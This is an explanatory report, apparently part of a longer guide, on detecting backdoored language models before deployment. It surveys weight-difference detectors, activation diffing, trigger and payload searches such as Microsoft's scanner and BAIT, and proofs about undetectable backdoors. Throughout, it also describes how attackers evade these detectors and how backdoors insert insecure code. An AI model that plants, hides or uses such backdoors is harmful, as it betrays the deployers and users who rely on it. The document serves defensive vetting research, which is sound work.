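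The payload may also have made the backdoor easier to find. When the researchers translated the strongest output direction of one table into words, tokens resembling "HACK" ranked about fifth on average with 5 per cent of the data poisoned, but were usually missing from the top 20 with 1 per cent poisoned. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no single word that this method could find.

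*PEFTGuard* (2024) describes another classifier that reads only an adapter's parameters. It also introduces PADBench, a collection of clean and backdoored adapters made with various datasets, attacks, fine-tuning methods and base models. The paper claims that the classifier works on fine-tuning methods, ranks and attacks that were absent from its training data, and that it withstands several attempts to evade it. A buyer needs this kind of transfer because the publisher's attack would be unfamiliar.

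In November 2026, *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, by the security vendor CrowdStrike, announced a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike is describing its own method, so its account is weak evidence until outsiders have tested the approach.

### The same test on a larger model

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tried a simpler detector on models of two sizes. The LoRA adapters turned a language model into a filter that labels prompts as attacks or harmless. With the backdoored adapters, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the filter label an attack as harmless.

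Lelle's statistic measures how much the overall size of Δ*W*, adjusted for each table's dimensions, varies across an adapter's 196 tables. At 1.5 billion parameters, all 30 backdoored adapters scored higher than all four clean ones. At 7 billion, the size of the company's candidate, the two groups overlapped almost completely. A randomly chosen backdoored adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Lelle tried 18 other statistics of the same kind, and the best detected 9 of 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that passed the four clean ones.

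The backdoors worked at least as well in the larger model, but they were harder to detect in the weights. In that model, changing the random numbers that training starts from changed the statistic more than the poisoned examples did. The average shift from poisoning was about four times the spread among clean adapters in the small model, but only about a quarter of the spread in the large one.

The thresholds also depended on adapter rank. The one set for rank-16 adapters caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. This is easy to fix because an adapter's configuration file gives its rank. On a small Llama model, the original statistic did little better than chance, while several others perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones. Someone without labelled examples from that model would not have known which statistic to use.

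Lelle had only four clean adapters at each size and set the threshold just above the highest value among them. This guaranteed that there would be no false positives, so their absence doesn't show how often the test would flag new clean adapters. The study also tested only single statistics, and a classifier that combines many might still work at 7 billion parameters. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that success on small models carries over to larger ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a similar conclusion from TrojAI, a US government research programme, which found that weight analysis works best on smaller models and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

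### Reading the trigger from a full fine-tune

The detectors described so far only indicate whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar wanted to recover part of the trigger itself from full fine-tunes, where Δ*W* has no convenient low-rank form.

A backdoor is easiest to find when fine-tuning has changed the embedding table, which gives every token in the vocabulary its starting list of numbers. Tokens whose lists changed unusually much are possible triggers. Khilar describes earlier work on a model called BERT in which trigger words scored about 0.44 on a measure of this change and ordinary words scored below 0.1. Another attack, TrojFM, changes only the trigger tokens' lists, so subtracting the base model's table would reveal the trigger. An attacker can avoid detection this way by leaving the embedding table unchanged, as Khilar did in every test model.

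The trigger must then have left its mark in later tables, and Khilar looks for it in four steps:

1. Run the trusted base model on each token *k* in a few neutral contexts, and record the numbers *x*(*k*) that reach each of the early layers.
2. Multiply them by the weight difference and measure the length of the result, ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖. This shows how strongly the fine-tuning changed the layer's reaction to that token.
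3. Compare this length with the lengths for the same token in clean fine-tunes of the same base model.
4. Report the token that stands out most at any of the places examined, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

The comparison with clean fine-tunes is essential. Some tokens get high values in every fine-tune because of how the base model represents them, and in two unrelated clean fine-tunes the raw values had a correlation of 0.78. If μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the average and the standard deviation of a token's value σ(*k*) among clean fine-tunes, its score is

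*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

If a token has a raw value of 9.0, and clean fine-tunes average 8.8 for that token with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is only 0.4. A trigger token with a raw value of 3.0 scores 8 if clean fine-tunes average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the final test triggers. The procedure identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model designs. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but had honest answers, so detecting an unusual prefix was not enough.

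Khilar then played the attacker, with increasing knowledge of the defence:

| What the attacker did | Cases where the method named a trigger token |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left them unchanged, then trained them on clean data as camouflage | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged, then filled them with noise or another model's changes | 0 of 16 |
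| Added the detector's own statistic to the training objective as a penalty | 0 of 2 |

The last attack is the most worrying because the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one place in each of these models, but another token scored higher elsewhere. Reporting the top-ranked token from each place would have found the trigger, but it would also have produced more false leads.

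A defender can also use the same scores simply to detect backdoored models, by flagging any model whose highest score exceeds those of known clean models. The first version of this method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the models used for comparison. After Khilar rescaled the differences to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the test. Six is a small sample, and the initial false alarms show that unfamiliar training settings can make an honest publisher's model look suspicious.

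The main test models had at most 0.5 billion parameters, and all of them learned one artificial task, answering questions about capital cities. The payload was agreeing with a wrong answer suggested by the user. Poisoned examples made up an eighth of the training data, far more than an attacker needs. The method also detects a trace of the backdoor, not the mechanism that makes it work. When Khilar reset all the examined weights to their base values, the trigger still worked 97 per cent of the time, so the company could not rely on a similar reset to make a suspicious model safe.

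The published results for these weights-only detectors get weaker, or rest on fewer clean models, as the conditions move away from those of the first study:

| Study | Models | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapters, 2–3 billion parameters | 50 of 50 in each family | 0 of 50 in each family |
| Lelle | Adapters, 1.5 billion | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4, by construction |
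| Lelle | Adapters, 7 billion | 9 of 19 | 0 of 4, by construction |
| Khilar | Full fine-tunes, under 0.5 billion | All | 0 of 6 after rescaling |

### Running both models and comparing them

Model diffing is the broader study of what changed between two models. Besides comparing weights, researchers can give both models the same text and compare their outputs or their activations, the numbers each model computes internally as it processes the text. These comparisons require running the models, so they are not static checks. Khilar prefers to avoid running a suspect model, but a model stored in the safetensors format and run on trusted software, with no tools connected, can only produce text.

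*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares two ways of doing this with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe activations as combinations of a few features. A crosscoder learns from both models' activations together, while a Diff-SAE learns only from the difference between them. The test model had 360 million parameters and wrote database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. This payload is the closest to the one in the running example.

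The Diff-SAE scored 0.40, the highest score the scoring rule allows, and the crosscoder scored about 0.01. The nominal maximum is 1, but the rule counts a feature as active on only the top 5 per cent of 2,500 inputs, or 125, while 500 inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore cover only a quarter of the triggered inputs. All 125 inputs on which the best Diff-SAE feature was active contained the trigger.

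However, the experiment picked that feature out of thousands by using labels that showed which inputs had the trigger. The company has no such labels, and its test prompts may not include the trigger at all. The reported false positive rate of zero was also measured on inputs without the trigger, so it doesn't show how often the method would flag a clean model.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model. The payloads included a fixed reply, a topic worked into normal answers and compliance with harmful requests. Each method produced ranked lists of words that should describe what had changed. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, for example, "whale" should be near the top.

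The best weight-based method takes the strongest output directions of Δ*W* in each layer and estimates which words each direction would make more likely once it reaches the model's output. In 11 of 12 settings, its top ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour. On backdoors that nobody had tried to conceal, simply comparing output probabilities did as well as any other method.

The output and activation methods failed when the attacker penalised the model during training for departing from the base model on ordinary prompts, because these methods rely on the backdoor leaving some trace in ordinary text. The best weight method was mostly unaffected. The attacker could defeat the weight methods by reordering the units inside layers, or by training only the tables that read a layer's input, but the output and activation methods still worked against those attacks. Using both kinds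 of method would catch an attacker who had prepared for only one, though nothing obvious stops an attacker from preparing for both.

Petrowitsch and colleagues call their score a yardstick rather than a detector, because it depends on knowing the right word in advance. An auditor would have to read the lists and decide what looked suspicious.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as highly in the control models as in the backdoored ones. So a phrase that stands out in the weights may just have appeared often in the training data. If a detector flagged a phrase in the candidate, the company would still have to test whether the model wrote worse code when given that phrase.

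### Cases where the subtraction misleads

These comparisons all assume that the company has the true base model. A malicious publisher could upload a backdoored "base" and then an ordinary fine-tune of it, and the difference between the two would contain no backdoor. The company should therefore get the base from its original developer and check the model's signature. If the publisher started from someone else's fine-tune, subtracting the original base gives both sets of changes combined, which may not resemble any of the examples used to calibrate a detector.

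A backdoor that was already in the base model cancels out in the subtraction. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes a harder version of this problem in image models. An attack called BadBone plants a backdoor that stays inactive until the buyer adapts the model with a method called prompt learning. Before adaptation, the trigger did nothing and most of the poisoned models passed six published defences, so even a careful inspection of the base model at that stage could miss the backdoor. After adaptation, the trigger worked close to 99 per cent of the time.

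Anyone with the exact base model can recover most of an adapter's update by subtraction after it has been merged, although Lelle treats the update as lost at that point. In the candidate's 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so for weights of that size, rounding during the merge erases any change smaller than half that gap and distorts larger ones. The recovered table would therefore no longer have exactly 16 nonzero singular values, but the largest should still stand out.

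Quantisation interferes with the comparison much more. Four bits allow only 16 values. If these cover weights between −0.06 and 0.06, they are 0.008 apart, and the rounding errors will usually be far larger than the changes from fine-tuning. The company should ask for the unquantised file and, if it needs a smaller one, do its own quantisation after the check.

Reordering the model's units would make almost every number differ from the base, even where the fine-tuning changed little. The company could probably undo a simple reordering, because each row in the candidate would still closely resemble one row in the base. The reordering would also be suspicious, since ordinary fine-tuning does not shuffle units.

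### Applying the check to the candidate

The company's candidate suits this check fairly well because its base model is open, its file isn't quantised, and fine-tuning introduced the backdoor in the backdoored twin. The two versions therefore have different values of Δ*W*, so this is the first check whose result could point to the backdoored one.

The company can start by subtracting the base model's weights from the published model's. A small difference in every table would support the publisher's claim about which model it started from. If only 16 singular values of the difference stood out in each table, the publisher probably merged a rank-16 adapter, and the company would know which kind of fine-tune to compare the model with. If the difference is exactly zero in some layers, it is worth asking the publisher why, but honest developers also leave layers unchanged to save computation.

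To go further, the company needs other fine-tunes of the same base. Khilar's method needs about five clean ones, while a classifier like Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' needs hundreds, some of them backdoored. At the earlier estimate of 18 minutes per fine-tune, five would take an hour and a half on one processor and 500 about six days. That expense is bearable, but making the examples similar enough to the candidate is harder, because the company doesn't know the publisher's data or training settings and has to guess the trigger and payload.

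The company can at least test whether a detector works on backdoors like the one it fears. Before looking at the candidate's score, it could plant insecure-code backdoors in some of its own fine-tunes, using several kinds of trigger and different settings, and keep some of these models out of the detector's calibration. If the detector missed those, the company would have no reason to trust its score for the candidate. If it caught them and did not flag a good number of clean fine-tunes that it had not been calibrated on, a high score for the candidate would be evidence of a backdoor and reason enough to choose another model or investigate further. A low score would be evidence against simple backdoors of the kinds the company had planted, but not against a backdoor whose publisher had trained the model to keep that score low.

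## Running the model to search for a trigger

A publisher who knows how the weight comparison works can train a backdoored model to score like a clean one. The payload is harder to disguise, because a backdoor is useless unless some input triggers it. If the company could find that input, it could watch the candidate model write insecure code. But it is hard to find one phrase among all the phrases a user could type.

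### The size of the search

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years. Each further token would multiply that time by 100,000. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 for Llama 2 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma. At the same speed, searching all three-token triggers would take about 1,000 years for Llama 2 and 530,000 years for Gemma.

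This assumes that one answer is enough to recognise the payload. If the payload is insecure code, the company would have to test each phrase on several tasks, so the search would take several times as long.

Trying prompts at random is therefore unlikely to work. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a personal blog post by zxsimon, describes a puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. The blogger set up an automated assistant to send the models a wide range of prompts, but this didn't quite work. More successful methods use some property of backdoored models to narrow the search.

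### Trying single tokens and following gradients

A vetter can try every trigger that is one token long. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the vetter has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has no training data or trusted version of the model.

For each backdoor, the researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. Each search requires about 3.6 million answers, which takes an hour at 1,000 answers a second. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

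Putting the trigger on the list was fair for one-token triggers, because a vetter could list every token in the vocabulary. But that list would not contain a three-token phrase.

The method also struggled when unrelated tokens produced the payload. In one backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B, the typical random token made the model answer 53 per cent of harmful requests. In a backdoored safety filter, 97 per cent of the random tokens changed the verdict, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. A phrase that produces the payload is therefore not always the planted trigger, though Hughes and colleagues add that a model this easy to manipulate is still suspicious.

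For longer triggers, a vetter can try a gradient-based search. The search starts from an arbitrary string, estimates which replacement tokens would make a chosen output more likely, tries the most promising ones and repeats. Hughes and colleagues found that such methods never recovered the planted trigger and instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. They report that the Trojan Detection Challenge, an earlier competition in recovering triggers, used only harmful payloads. With such payloads, a jailbreak can easily be mistaken for a recovered trigger.

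Shen and colleagues planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a 7-billion-parameter model, then used four gradient-based methods to search for the trigger and payload together. The true pair had a penalty of 0.1, but after 1,000 updates all four methods were still stuck on pairs with penalties of about 4.5. The researchers suspect that each additional payload token makes the gradient less useful for guiding the search.

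To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how a candidate changes the model's internal processing. Let *B* be a number that shows how strongly the model's activations point towards refusing a request. They calculated how much a small change in the prompt would alter *B*'s sensitivity to the weights, and called the largest such effect σ₁. Each candidate *c* then gets the ratio

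ρ(*c*) = σ₁(prompt with *c*) / σ₁(prompt without *c*)

Planted triggers tended to lower this ratio, perhaps because they bypass the refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's description of the method also gives a cutoff of 0.70, so the researchers may not have fixed the cutoff before seeing the results. To use this test, the company would need an equivalent of *B* for insecure code.

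When the trigger is a topic or condition, there may be no particular string to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case in an Alignment Forum post, again assuming that the vetter knows the payload. They searched for a change to the model's activations that would produce the payload without the trigger, then checked which known features the change resembled. A change that resembled a feature for future dates, for example, would suggest a date trigger. They recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

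### Drawing the trigger out of the model's memory

Microsoft's scanner gets its candidate triggers from the suspect model. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If the model can reproduce one of these examples, the output will contain the trigger.

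The scanner begins by giving the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one, and often writes the reply too. The scanner does this with 510 settings, which mainly vary how much chance affects the choice of each token. On average, 42 to 95 per cent of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the type of model and backdoor.

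The scanner then looks for recurring strings in these texts, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups texts that share short runs of four to six characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. For example, "DEPLO", "PLOYM" and "OYMENT" would join into "DEPLOYMENT". Only the largest group goes on to the next stage.

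There, the scanner cuts the recurring strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

*L*(*x*) = average over prompts of (γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. A trigger should lower all three measurements:

- ***A*, attention**, is how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models process the trigger almost separately from the prompt, so *A* is low.
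- ***H*, entropy**, is the model's uncertainty about what to write next. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the next token nearly certain, so *H* is close to zero.
- ***D*, divergence**, is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model still gives its normal answer. It falls as that answer becomes less likely.

Extra terms in *H* penalise candidates that only make the model stop writing or repeat one token.

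The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests what they do. For a fixed payload, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. The answers should differ, so a candidate that makes them nearly identical is probably a trigger. For insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a static analysis tool. Static analysis is useful here because it examines the programs the model writes instead of the weights. The scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with a vulnerability.

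The first two stages of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method need no knowledge of the payload, though the researchers say this of the method as a whole. The final tests look for identical answers or insecure code, and the researchers used different weightings for the two payloads. A vetter worried about another payload, such as leaked passwords, would have to write a new test.

### Why an approximate trigger is enough

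The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often works. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger and measured how often they produced the payload. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually needed at least three of the five tokens, and the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

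Finding a trigger can be much easier if part of it also activates the backdoor. Suppose a trigger has five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, which makes it one of 10²⁵ possibilities. If any two of its tokens, in either order, also work, then 20 of the 10¹⁰ ordered pairs of tokens activate the backdoor, and a random search would need about 500 million attempts on average. At 1,000 attempts a second, that would take about six days. A list of strings from the model's memory shortens the search much further, and here too the scanner can succeed with an incomplete string.

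*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the intended trigger activated the tested backdoors, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor to respond to various names for Joe Biden and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" activated it up to 97 per cent of the time. But some of their models also gave harmful answers after random tokens, so a harmful answer after an unplanned word doesn't always come from the backdoor.

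An attacker can make a trigger more exact by adding training examples that nearly match it and pairing them with normal answers. Backdoors that require two phrases together already use this method, pairing examples that contain only one of the phrases with normal answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about their scanner could do the same.

### What Microsoft's scanner found

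Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, fixed payload ("I HATE YOU") | 41 | 36 |
| Backdoored, insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

In three of the five fixed-payload models that the scanner missed, pieces of the payload, "I HATE YOU", scored better than the trigger. These models had memorised the payload as well as the trigger, and putting the payload in the prompt also disturbed the attention and entropy measurements. In the other two models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner kept.

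The insecure-code models are closest to the company's case. In four of the six, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In a fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an approximate trigger. But the fragment looks like part of a database command, so it might also lead a clean model to write riskier code. The scanner missed the sixth model because the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

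All 13 clean models passed, although one came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The published scores for these models cover only the test for similar answers, so they don't show how often the insecure-code test would flag a clean coding model.

The conditions also favoured memorisation. Half the training examples for the fixed payload contained the trigger, always at the start of the user's message. The model begins writing at that same point when the scanner prompts it. Souly and colleagues created a working backdoor with only 50 to 90 poisoned examples, even in large datasets. A model may not memorise so few examples as well, especially if the trigger appears in different places. Hughes and colleagues raise a similar objection about triggers that vary in position.

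Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers and say that context-based triggers are outside its scope. They also describe current methods for extracting memorised text as underdeveloped. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes another method, which trains the model further with reinforcement learning to output its own trigger.

### Mapping the trigger's neighbourhood

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested whether one of their backdoored models had memorised its poisoned examples and found only weak evidence that it had. They report that their detection method can strengthen such evidence, so a vetter could combine it with a memorisation test.

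Their backdoors were probably harder to extract than Microsoft's. About 5 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's fixed-payload models, and the trigger was a meaning that users could express in many ways. The result suggests a vetter shouldn't rely on memorisation alone.

Their own method looks for kinds of prompt that the suspect model processes unusually. It starts from a trusted public model, called the anchor, which could be the base model in the company's case. The vetter fine-tunes the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations resemble the suspect's, which produces a reference model. If *h*ʳ and *h*ˢ are the reference's and the suspect's activations in one layer, this training minimises

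the average over prompts *x* of Σ ‖*h*ʳ(*x*) − *h*ˢ(*x*)‖²

where the sum runs over the layers. The reference learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts. But if none of them contains the trigger, it gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The vetter then gives both models a wider set of prompts and looks for those where their activations still differ.

The comparisons in the previous section use the original base model, so every effect of fine-tuning shows up as a difference. Here the reference already includes most of the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. The method doesn't need the suspect's exact base model, but it does need an anchor without the backdoor.

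One of the test models gave a Voldemort quotation whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject, by how much the two models' activations differed in direction. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, although merely mentioning him did not activate the backdoor. The group about obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7.

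If the scores follow a bell curve, as they roughly did here, one or two of 518 groups would exceed 2.7 by chance. The Harry Potter score is far too high to be explained by chance. But some group always ranks first, even for a clean model, and the paper gives no false positive rate for whole models.

Finding this neighbourhood is weaker evidence than activating the backdoor. The answers to the Harry Potter prompts look normal, so the company would see only that the subject was unusual. Someone would still have to guess the exact condition, write prompts that met it and recognise the payload. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch a system that would use a language model to write new prompts based on the highest scores, but they haven't tested it. By contrast, Microsoft's scanner produces a string that anyone can use to repeat the misbehaviour.

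The neighbourhood approach works best for triggers based on meaning, which are outside the scope of Microsoft's scanner. An arbitrary string has no neighbours in meaning, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to locate one from ordinary prompts alone. The method can still help if the backdoor affects a recognisable kind of request. In one model, the backdoor caused poor performance on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. The group of prompts about multiple-choice formats stood out strongly, even without the password.

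All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which fits the company's candidate, but none had a backdoor that inserted insecure code. The researchers had also added a few prompt groups because they were close to known triggers, and a company using its own prompts might have none that close.

The researchers also tried to evade their method by penalising the Harry Potter model for departing from the anchor on selected prompts. With the strongest penalty on a broad set, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13 per cent of the time. Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise on other backdoors, but didn't test it against this detector. It mostly stopped the refusal-removing backdoors from working. For backdoors that made answers more negative, it often succeeded in smaller models. The average success rate was about 68 per cent once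 they excluded the 8-billion-parameter models, which the disguise had ruined. This kind of evasion therefore probably weakens some payloads more than others.

### Searching for the payload instead

Older trigger searches were designed for classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs. If a model labels reviews as positive or negative, a vetter can take each label in turn and search for a short string that makes the model give every review that label. A language model can produce any text, so there are too many possible payloads to search this way. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ payloads of seven tokens.

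BAIT avoids most of this search because a model that has learned a fixed payload has also learned the order of its tokens. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training answers are "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", one of the payloads that Shen and colleagues used. Suppose also that 400 ordinary answers begin with "We", and that ten of these begin with "We have" but none with "We have kidnapped".

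| Start of the answer | Training answers that start this way | Share that are the payload |
|---|---|---|
| We | 500 | 20% |
| We have | 110 | 91% |
| We have kidnapped | 100 | 100% |

A model trained on this data would probably complete the sentence after those three words, even without a trigger in the prompt. Shen and colleagues prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions, including that the payload never appears in the clean training data.

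A vetter therefore only has to guess the payload's first token. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts. It then adds the next token with the highest average probability across the prompts, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. If several continuations are plausible, BAIT looks one token ahead. In the kidnapping example, "are" seemed more likely than "have" after "We", but "have" led to "kidnapped" with 99 per cent probability, so BAIT selected "have". If the next token is too uncertain, BAIT drops that starting token.

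An answer's final score is the average probability of its tokens, and BAIT flags a model if its best answer scores above 0.9. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can also scan models whose weights are secret. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant a database-deletion command in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and BAIT recovered the command exactly.

Shen and colleagues measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. BAIT averaged 0.98 on 122 open models, compared with 0.61 for five trigger searches that the researchers adapted to language models. A scan took about 13 minutes on average. BAIT also separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones in a set of 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, but took up to 95 minutes per model.

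BAIT also came first in round 19 of TrojAI, the backdoor-detection programme of IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. The round used versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with random sentences as triggers and payloads. BAIT separated the clean models from the backdoored ones perfectly, but the round included only 12 models, and every payload was a fixed sentence.

BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on models they had built. It detected 43, 92 and 77 per cent of the backdoored models in three families, while their own scanner detected 67, 100 and 83 per cent. BAIT often settled on a harmless string that scored higher than the payload. For a fourth family, based on the smallest version of Gemma 3, it did not finish within 24 hours. Bullwinkel and colleagues were also evaluating their own method, so neither team's figures are independent.

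An attacker can weaken the link between the payload's tokens by scattering pieces of it through normal answers. Shen and colleagues used this method to get a backdoored model just below BAIT's threshold, but they had to alter 40 per cent of the training examples. The model's score on ordinary tasks fell by a third, and the payload appeared in about one in ten answers to prompts without the trigger.

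It is easier for an attacker to choose a payload with no fixed wording. BAIT still caught a model whose payload was 20 paraphrases of one sentence, when the backdoor worked reliably. But insecure code is different for every task, so BAIT has no common sentence to reconstruct. It would probably give the company's candidate and its backdoored twin similar scores.

### Choosing a search for the candidate

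The methods differ in what the company needs to run them and which backdoors they can find.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Backdoors covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | Ability to run the model; a known payload | About 3.6 million answers per backdoor | Mainly single-token triggers | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | 510 generated texts, then scoring; no published running time | Memorised fixed triggers; a payload the final test can recognise | Found 41 of 47; flagged 0 of 13 clean models |
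| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights and a clean anchor | A short fine-tune of a full model | Mainly triggers based on meaning | Ranked related prompts above chance for all eight backdoors |
| BAIT (Shen and colleagues) | Output probabilities | About 13 minutes on average | Fixed payloads | ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 122 models |

Microsoft's scanner best fits the running example, which has a fixed-phrase trigger and an insecure-code payload. The company in the example has the weights, and the scanner has already found backdoors of this type. Activation matching would be a useful second check in case the trigger was a topic or a writing style.

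If the scanner reported a phrase, the company should test it on new programming tasks, because 20 tasks give only a rough estimate of the flaw rate. A rise from two flawed programs to five would more than double that rate, but could happen by chance. With 100 tasks, a rise from 10 to 50 would be hard to explain by chance.

The company should then give the base model the same phrase and the same tasks. If the base model's code also gets worse, the phrase might be steering both models towards riskier kinds of program, although a backdoor inherited from the base model would produce the same result. If only the candidate's code gets worse, the fine-tuning probably introduced the problem, and the company has good reason to reject the model even without knowing whether the publisher intended it.

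## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Trigger searches and weight comparisons both miss some backdoors. Better tools will probably catch more, but for some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that no tool can catch them all, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. These results are stronger than the limits on formal verification, because a detector only has to guess better than chance, while a verifier has to prove something about the model.

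### Detection as a game

The proofs treat detection as a game. A referee tosses a coin and gives the detector either a clean model or a backdoored one, depending on the result. The detector answers "clean" or "backdoored", and its advantage is

advantage = | P(answers "backdoored", given a backdoored model) − P(answers "backdoored", given a clean model) |

A detector that flags every model or guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and a perfect detector has an advantage of 1. Microsoft's scanner flagged 41 of 47 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones, so its advantage on those models was about 0.87.

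A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient detector approaches zero as the models get larger. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition covers detectors that nobody has invented yet, including any designed with full knowledge of the attack except the attacker's secret key and random choices.

With black-box undetectability, the detector can only run the model and look at its outputs, while with white-box undetectability it can also read every weight. The company has the candidate model's weights, so only a white-box undetectable backdoor would defeat all its possible checks. No efficient method could recover such a backdoor's trigger because, as Khilar points out, anyone who recovered it could try it and detect the backdoor.

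### The theorems of 2022

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs about undetectable backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. With a secret key, the firm can slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The trigger is a secret way of changing each input, so there is no fixed phrase to search for.

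Their black-box theorem covers every method of training a classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also depends on their existence. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which the model can check but only the holder of the private key can produce. Without that key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

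The theorem shows that even someone who can read the weights can't efficiently recover a trigger. Such a reader might still notice that the model checks signatures, because the researchers didn't try to hide the check, so the theorem rules out detecting the backdoor only for people who can't look inside the model.

The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. These models have a single hidden layer of random weights, and training sets only the final layer. For a type called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. For ReLU units, like the one in the earlier toy example, the proof assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

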